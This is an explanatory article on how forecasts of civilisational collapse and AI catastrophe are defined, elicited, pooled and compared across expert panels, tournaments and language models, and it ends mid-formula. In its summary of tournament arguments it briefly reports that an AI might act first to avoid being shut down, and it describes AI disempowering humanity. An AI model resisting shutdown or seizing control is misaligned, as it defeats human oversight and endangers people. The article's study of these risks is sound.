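# Forecasting the probability of civilisational collapse by a given date

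## What is being forecast: the event, the threshold and the date

A forecast of civilisational collapse is an estimate, usually a percentage, of how likely civilisation is to break down, or a large part of humanity to die, by a given date, usually 2030, 2050 or 2100. These estimates come from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, public prediction websites and individual scientists. Forecasters consider causes including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Collapse here means a large and lasting loss of population, output or social order, but this definition does not specify how large or lasting the loss must be, or which kind of loss counts.

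Published probabilities of collapse range from well under 1% to above 99%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the world, but much of it comes from people answering different questions under the same name. A reader cannot compare two figures without knowing the event, threshold and date each one refers to.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A forecaster who puts 5% on collapse by 2100 is expressing a degree of belief, since nobody can run the twenty-first century a thousand times and count the collapses. The forecaster considers collapse about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. Two careful people can reach different probabilities from the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake.

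Many of the best-known figures are conditional probabilities, which give the probability of an event supposing that something else is true, written P(event | condition). An unconditional probability covers every way the future might go. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a large nuclear war this century, a 30% chance of collapse if the war happens, and a 1% chance of collapse if it does not. The unconditional probability of collapse is then 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.068, or about 7%. One newspaper could report that this forecaster gives a 30% chance of collapse and another could report 7%, without either making an arithmetic error.

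A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which exist for elections and interest rates but not for civilisational collapse.

Superforecasters are generalists who scored very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they have the best records on questions that get resolved. Survey organisers often question them alongside subject experts, as in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament's organisers credit the superforecasters with accuracy over short time horizons. That accuracy does not establish whether they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

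### Six events with overlapping names

Recent surveys most often use a death toll as the threshold, defining a global catastrophe as an event in which at least 10% of the people alive die within a set period, usually five years. With a world population just over eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. For comparison, the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity over six years.

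Small differences in wording matter even here. Some question writers count deaths among the people alive at the start of the five years, and others count the fall in total population, which also depends on births. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of those alive today will die within five years even without a catastrophe, while births more than make up the loss. A sudden disaster would meet both thresholds at nearly the same size, but a slower one could meet the death threshold while births kept the total population from falling far enough to meet the other.

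A world that lost a tenth of its people would not necessarily have collapsed. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population within a few years, yet most of the continent's kingdoms, courts and churches carried on. A 95% loss would leave about 400 million people, roughly the world population of the fourteenth century, and few would hesitate to call that a collapse. Even then, the survivors might rebuild. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities on public questions, the user jzima (2017) wrote a question on human extinction by 2100. In autumn 2025, it appeared beside a second question, on whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Forecasters put the probability of that at 22%.

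Extinction is the clearest of these events, but philosophers worry most about a wider category, existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers and rejects a simpler definition that counts only extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out some day, so extinction as such cannot be what makes an event a catastrophe. The wider definition is hard to check because nobody can observe a permanent loss of potential. Question writers have therefore used limits such as a world population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, lasting for a million years.

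Limits like those leave out a future that many people would count as an existential catastrophe. AI systems might take permanent control of the world, killing hundreds of millions of people in the process but leaving the rest alive and adequately fed. Population and output would stay far above the limits, and shops could still be full and the lights on. This kind of outcome is called disempowerment, which means humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. The definitions of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI cover different ranges of outcomes.

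Collapse can mean falling output and welfare. In work with World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, it means industrial production, food and population peak and then decline over decades, without any single disaster.

| Event | Usual threshold | Collapse in ordinary speech? | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least 10% of people die within five years | Often, but not always | Yes |
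| Near extinction | Population falls by at least 95% | Yes | Possibly |
| Extinction | No humans left | Yes, in its most extreme form | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | In some cases | No, by definition |
| Disempowerment | Permanent loss of control over the future | Not if daily life goes on | No, by definition |
| Falling output and welfare | Long decline in production, food or living standards | Yes, if deep enough | Yes |

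People who quote a p(doom), the informal name for one's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, rarely say which event they mean. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Scribner collected figures of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (for a "catastrophic outcome") and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called all such numbers wild guesses. Because these figures don't share an event or a date, Musk and Hinton may not agree despite giving similar figures, and Musk and Yampolskiy may disagree less than it seems.

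### How far the threshold moves the number

The effect of the choice of event is clearest when the forecasters and the date stay fixed and only the event changes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, came close to this comparison in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

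For a global catastrophe caused by AI, with more than 10% of people dead within five years, the experts' median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The same experts' 62% for the smaller event in the same year is about 60 times the slow-progress figure and about 12 times the rapid-progress one. The large gap makes sense because the catastrophe requires about sixteen million times as many deaths. The experts mostly expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and one badly timed failure in a power grid or a hospital network could cause enough deaths.

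The choice of threshold also affects how much two groups seem to disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%, a ratio of about two to one. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%, a ratio of six to one. A writer can therefore make experts and superforecasters look close together or far apart by choosing which event to report.

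The choice of what to forecast also affects which danger ranks highest. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* splits the problem into several questions. The main one, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers a fall of that size during any five-year period, from any cause. In August 2025 the forecast was 35%, from 398 forecasters. Other questions cover what would cause such a catastrophe and whether it would go on to reduce the population by 95% or more. To count as near extinction, the population must fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25.

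On the page of Tamay's climate question in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters gave a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill 95% of the population. The same conditional probability was 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 1% for a climate disaster. Nuclear war might reasonably rank near the top for someone concerned with the death of a tenth of humanity, but on these numbers someone concerned only with near extinction would look mainly at AI.

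In June 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying this by the 35% and 22% forecasts gives just under 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people. That matches the 2% on a question by lbiii (2024) about whether AI will bring the population below 5,000 before 2100. But it is hard to reconcile with the extinction question, where forecasters gave only 1% to humans dying out from all causes together. The figures are compatible only if some people survive to the end of the century in at least half of the futures where AI leaves fewer than 5,000 alive. More likely, different people answered the different questions. Crowd forecasts on neighbouring thresholds do not form one consistent set of beliefs, and differences of a percentage point or two between them mean very little.

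### A "catastrophic" threshold of a million deaths

The largest recent study to use the word "catastrophic" set its threshold much lower than 10% of humanity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers split AI risk into 24 kinds, and each expert rated only those within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

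The average probability of catastrophic harm was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. The average was 16.6% for competition between AI developers and 12.8% for false information.

*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the University of Queensland's summary accompanying the study, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The study's full scale covers ten kinds of harm and includes, at the same level, a total surveillance state and a blackout across several countries. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the university, instructed experts to go by the most severe kind of harm wherever several were possible,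 so reaching the threshold for any one of the ten was enough to count as catastrophic.

The $100 billion threshold is probably the easiest of these to reach, since it is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The researchers first set it at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that annually. The wording also does not require one dramatic event. A panellist quoted by PPC Land complained that 200 graphic designers each losing a year's pay of $50,000 would pass $1 million, the line for "substantial" harm. At that salary, two million people losing a year's pay would count as a catastrophe, though most readers would take the term to mean mass death.

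The figures are also conditional on "business as usual", in which companies and governments keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risk. Under a second scenario, with pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, though none dropped below 5%. The experts did not estimate how likely either scenario was, so the study gives no unconditional probabilities.

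This largely explains why much lower figures elsewhere need not contradict the Delphi panel. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for an event that kills 800 million people, whereas the Delphi threshold was one million. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while most tournaments report medians. On Tamay's climate question, the same 188 people gave a median of 1% and a mean of 6.6%. The Delphi panel also consisted of specialists judging their own subjects, some of whom had put themselves forward, and the researchers concede that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general.

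A better comparison is with the LEAP question on smaller harm events, which has the same $100 billion threshold. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their medians for 2050 gives about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, close to the upper Delphi figures. The comparison is rough, because the LEAP question required a single event and counted 50 deaths as enough, and because multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. Still, it suggests that the panels differ less about the next five years than their headline figures imply.

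The 18 risks overlap, so adding their probabilities does not show that some catastrophe is nearly certain by 2030. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one of the risks occurs. None of the 24 numbers is a probability of collapse, because a loss of money or privacy is enough to qualify as a catastrophe.

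### What a question writer has to fix

A usable question first needs a threshold in units that somebody records. Deaths and dollars meet this test reasonably well, but "social order" hardly meets it at all. If several kinds of harm can qualify, the writer also has to say whether one is enough and whether small losses can be added together to reach the threshold.

The period over which the harm must occur is easy to confuse with the deadline. In "a 10% fall within any five years before 2100", five years is the period and 2100 is the deadline. The period determines whether slow declines count. If the world population shrank by 1.5% a year for twenty years, it would fall by about a quarter overall but only about 7% in any five years, so the question would resolve as "no". That may be right for a question about sudden disasters, but it excludes most of what historians mean by collapse. The question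 also needs a rule for a catastrophe that begins in 2098 but doesn't reach 10% until 2101.

The hardest choice may be how to attribute cause. If a government misreads an AI system's warning and launches nuclear weapons, forecasters could disagree about whether AI caused the catastrophe. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. Forecasters who disagree about attribution could expect the same future and still give very different probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe. Asking about catastrophe from any cause avoids this problem but no longer isolates the risk from AI.

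Someone has to judge whether the forecast event happened, and the answer can depend on the question's exact wording. LEAP respondents forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this did not count because the models had already been released. For a question on democratic backsliding, the institute relied on an outside body's judgement, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's yearly Democracy Index.

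No such index exists for disempowerment, and a global catastrophe might well shut down the statistical offices that count deaths. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so Metaculus's extinction question, scheduled to resolve in January 2100, can only ever be resolved as "no".

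## Asking experts, forecasters and language models

Once a question has a threshold, a deadline and a rule for settling it, the easiest way to get a probability is to give people a questionnaire. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal one, giving their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19% (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*).

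Respondents also estimated the extinction risk from eight separate causes. The median estimates were 5% each for superintelligent AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars together, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. All eight figures, including the three smaller ones not listed here, add up to about 17.6%, close to the 19% for the total, even though some of the causes overlap (a nuclear war is also a war).

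Oddly, the median answer for superintelligent AI was 5% both for at least a billion deaths and for extinction, as if an AI that killed a billion people would always go on to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the corresponding medians were 5% and 0.05%.

Sandberg and Bostrom were wary of their results. They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the published medians are too high. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a question splits an event into its parts, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Respondents had plenty of such examples because they were in the middle of a four-day conference about catastrophes.

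### From questionnaire to elicitation

An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people or AI systems. The more careful ones follow roughly the same steps, most of which are meant to correct faults like those of 2008.

The organisers first recruit participants, and their choice of whom to ask may influence the result more than anything they do later. People who study a danger know more about it, but many chose the subject because it already worried them. Generalists with good forecasting records don't have that bias, but they may know little about the subject. The organisers then write the questions, which involves choices about thresholds and causes.

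Each person next makes a forecast in private, because the first number a group hears tends to anchor the other forecasts. Participants then see one another's answers and reasons, usually in writing and often without names. The Delphi panel on AI risks worked this way, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out that the method limits the pressure to conform. After reading the reasons, participants may revise their forecasts. The organisers then pool the individual answers into one figure.

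Forecasting tournaments add a reward for accuracy. Organisers pay participants according to a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. This works well for an election next autumn, but it fails for a question about 2100, because most participants will be dead by then and nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that could stand in for the long-run outcome. Karger and Tetlock began their own attempt at a better design three months after the paper appeared.

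### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that prioritises existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert group was far from a random sample of people with the relevant knowledge.

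Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team also wrote a rationale setting out its members' main arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes three kinds of incentive. Forecasters could win prizes for good rationales and earn rewards for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For the distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gives a forecast and also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The score depends on how well participants predict the others' answers, which the organisers can check at once. The hope is that someone who is good at guessing other people's considered views will also be good at forecasting the event.

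At the end of the process, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction by the same date, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 6% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The 30 AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the 88 superforecasters who answered put it at 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was less than six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for one by 2030 was 35 times as high, at 0.35% compared with 0.01%.

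The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, giving it a 4% chance, but they put its chance of causing extinction at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers the plausible explanation that a nuclear war would leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands, while an AI might deliberately hunt them down. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% and from a natural pathogen at 1%. These two estimates come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information.

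The superforecasters' medians for separate causes of catastrophe sum to about 8%, reasonably close to their 9% for the total. For extinction, the separate medians sum to less than 0.5%, but the median for the total was 1%. Medians for separate causes don't have to sum to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have allowed for unlisted dangers. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.5% and 1%.

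### Four months of argument and little movement

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgement, and the two groups' views would converge.

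Both sides made reasonable arguments. In Hadshar's summary of the team rationales, doubters pointed to the difficulty of killing millions of people who live very remotely, and argued that humans would probably defend themselves and use AI to improve their security. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried forecasters answered that companies would hand over control because it would be much more efficient. They listed several ways an AI could kill on a large scale, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains, and some argued that it might need to succeed only once. An AI system could also have a reason to act first, to prevent people from shutting it down.

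Karger and colleagues find the stalemate hard to explain if the participants were patiently weighing evidence. They find it easier to explain if the participants were looking for confirmation of their views, on questions that would resolve too far in the future for a wrong answer to embarrass them. As support, they report that the forecasters most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These forecasters also overestimated how worried everyone else was. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war too. This suggests that participants disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general.

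Several participants had a simpler explanation, that little real arguing took place. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers assigned each participant at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. Astral Codex Ten quotes McCluskey's account at length.

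Participants from other teams described the same problem in comments under the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Their dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls because they had never changed their own mind, or anyone else's, in a comment thread. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final expert medians come from the more persistent half of an already unusual group.

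The institute later tested whether better discussion would help. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but they barely converged. This counts against the complaint that the tournament failed mainly because participants didn't engage enough, although it doesn't show that the tournament's discussions were good.

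In the follow-up, the two groups also gave unexpectedly similar answers when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%, whereas their estimates for this century had differed 250-fold. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous but expected the danger to take longer to arrive.

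The case for trusting the lower XPT figures rests partly on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers. In both groups, people who scored well tended to give lower risks. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. This would favour the superforecasters if skill at predicting opinions carried over to predicting catastrophes, but nobody has yet shown that it does over such long periods. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters owed their advantage in reciprocal scoring to predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's views.

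These figures are out of date as a measure of what informed people believe in late 2026. Participants made their last updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute went back to a few of them in May 2023 and found that they had mostly not changed their minds, but it did not repeat the full exercise. The XPT is still useful for its design and for what it revealed about disagreement.

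### The 2026 expert panel

LEAP is the better source for current human opinion. Respondents explain their forecasts in writing. Each wave of the survey covers different subjects, which have included robotics, the economy and security. Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, had questions about global catastrophe.

The slow-progress and rapid-progress forecasts from that wave are conditional, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports medians for the experts' overall, unconditional forecasts. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, it was 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. On these medians, AI accounts for about half of the total risk this century.

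These forecasts are much lower than those of the 2022 experts, who gave 12% for AI and 20% for any cause by 2100. It would be surprising if four years of very fast AI progress had made experts less worried. The comparison doesn't show that it did, because the two groups consist of different people. Many of the XPT experts worked on existential risk or had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's experts gave nearly the same probability of catastrophe from any cause as the 2022 superforecasters (10% against 9%), but more than twice the probability for AI. Differences in recruitment could explain most of these results. A panel that kept the same members from 2022 to 2026 would have shown whether experts changed their minds, and LEAP's repeated waves may eventually provide similar evidence.

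The medians for 2030 were similar, at 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026, but the time left before the deadline had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. Taken at face value, these medians imply that the LEAP experts see somewhat more risk per remaining year than the XPT experts did. The difference could easily be noise, because the medians are so small and come from two different groups.

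### Language models as forecasters

People get tired of forecasting, and a panel that meets every few months can't keep up with the news. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to AI models every week. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

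According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads the pages it selects, and then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The institute takes the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. Besides the catastrophe questions, AIRO covers AI-enabled disempowerment and smaller harms from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI, and some of its forecasts are conditional on how capable AI becomes. Its thresholds for the smaller harms mix deaths, illness and money. One is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a forecast on that question also covers events that cause that much damage but kill fewer people.

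On September 10, 2026, the models' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19% for the same dates. The table shows these alongside the human medians.

| Forecasters | AI-caused, by 2030 | AI-caused, by 2050 | AI-caused, by 2100 | Any cause, by 2100 |
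|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than double those of the LEAP experts and very close to those of the XPT experts from 2022. This might be a coincidence, but the models might also be drawing on published estimates, since the XPT report is among the best-known sources on the subject and a model with web access can easily find it. If they are, AIRO partly repeats older human forecasts, and treating it as an independent source would count the same opinions twice.

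Four forecasts is also a very small sample. The lowest forecast for 2050 was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The other two averaged 6%, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far below them. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the agreement could reflect shared training methods. The institute argues for using the models' forecasts because they have recently been accurate on questions that resolve within months, but that accuracy may not carry over to forecasts for 2050.

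A much larger survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), asked 241 models from 33 developers one question, five times at each reasoning setting, without web access. The question, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline and counts futures in which nobody dies, so the answers can't go in the same table as AIRO's.

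The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers therefore suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among the people whose writing they were trained on. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and other explanations may have drawn on them without mentioning it.

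Some of the pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of risk. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the best guess, although at maximum effort the models' intervals widened towards higher risk. Estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older ones, perhaps only because newer models share more training data, but were no higher on average. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but rightly says that the data don't show this.

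In the study, repeated runs of the same model at the same setting often gave different numbers, and a single answer was much less reliable than the average of five. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a p(doom) can therefore get a more reliable answer by averaging several runs. Averaging reduces the noise, but it does not correct an error that every model has learned from the same texts.

### Turning many answers into one

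The 1,321 answers from researchers in Kauk's comparison had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When opinions spread over several orders of magnitude, as they do on extinction, the method used to combine them can change the headline figure more than new evidence would.

Suppose five people put the probability of a collapse by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The mean of their answers is about 8.5%, and the median, or middle answer, is 2%.

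A third rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. The five answers have odds of about 0.0001, 0.00503, 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.429. Multiplying these together and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds of 0.0137. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus themselves converts them back into a probability of 0.0137 / 1.0137, or about 1.4%.

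The same five answers therefore give a combined risk of 8.5%, 2% or 1.4%, depending on the rule. The results differ because each rule is sensitive to a different part of the spread, which is easiest to see by changing one answer at a time.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
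| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answers. The 30% answer alone contributes 6 of the 8.5 percentage points, while lowering the most optimistic answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% would barely change the mean. The same change would lower the geometric mean substantially, because the geometric mean depends on the ratios between answers. The median would stay the same.

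Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. If one of the five people is right and nobody can tell which, then each estimate deserves a weight of one fifth and the mean is the correct probability. This is the same arithmetic as weighting the futures with and without a nuclear war. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might prefer the mean because it takes into account a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30%, which matters a great deal.

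The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five people are making noisy guesses from the same evidence, with errors that are as likely to halve the odds as to double them. Another advantage is that if a discovery leads all five to double their odds, the pooled odds double too, while the odds implied by the mean rise by a factor of only about 1.7. Its weakness is that one carelessly tiny estimate can pull the result down, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

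Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 people in the XPT gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. Presumably they meant that the risk was too small to be worth specifying. Grilo left the zeros out, converted the remaining forecasts to average yearly risks and pooled them in several ways. For AI extinction, the mean was 0.120% a year, the median 0.0129% and the geometric mean of odds 0.00548%. The highest of these is about 22 times the lowest.

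Individual forecasters disagreed by much more than even that range. After removing the zeros, Grilo found that the 95th percentile forecast was about 489,000 times the 5th percentile forecast. No pooling rule can turn answers like these into a shared opinion, and readers can infer very little from a published median of 0.38% about what any particular superforecaster believed.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses medians for the XPT and AIRO. This is a sensible default for describing a group, because a few people who misread the question or mistyped a number can't distort a median much. But a median also discards most of the information in extreme forecasts, including the warnings that would matter most if they were right. Ideally, a report of a group's median should also give the mean and the spread, and a comparison between groups needs to use the same statistic for both.

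### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of this assumes that a person who writes 2% means 2%. For small probabilities, there is good reason to doubt it.

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI, broadly in line with the experts. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their answers as "a 1-in-X chance" instead, after seeing ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

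Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first of those answers fell by a factor of 750,000, though nothing about the world had changed between the two surveys. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind and took their cue from the form, rather than holding a settled belief that one of the formats distorted. People filling in a box for a percentage tend to write a whole number between 1 and 99, while those shown a list that mentions lightning and presidents tend to think in millions.

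The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had the larger effect. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one reader thought that odds would lower the answers even with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and other very rare events. Another expected the rare examples to matter more, and proposed a test that would separate the two effects by giving one group percentages with rare examples and another group odds with common ones.

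It is also unclear how much this problem affects professionals. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, since most experts had already thought about the questions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the first reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, because an error a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The XPT medians could therefore be too high or too low. The superforecasters' 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 warrants particular caution, because few people have practice in distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from one in a hundred thousand.

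The format affects readers as well. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks as "1 in X", because people may see the larger number and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. For probabilities below 1%, it suggests avoiding decimals by using frequencies out of a fixed number of people. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction and the experts' 3% then become 38 and 300 chances in 10,000. An organiser could ask for each forecast as both a percentage and a frequency and query any that don't match, which would at least catch misplaced decimal points.

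## Using past frequencies and converting between dates

A forecast for 2100 covers many more years than a forecast for 2030, so it should be higher even if the annual risk stays constant. To compare the two, forecasters convert each into a hazard rate, the probability that collapse happens in a given year if it has not already happened. This conversion also puts forecasts in the same units as historical frequencies.

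### From a deadline to a yearly rate

If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The probability that the event happens at some point in those T years is therefore
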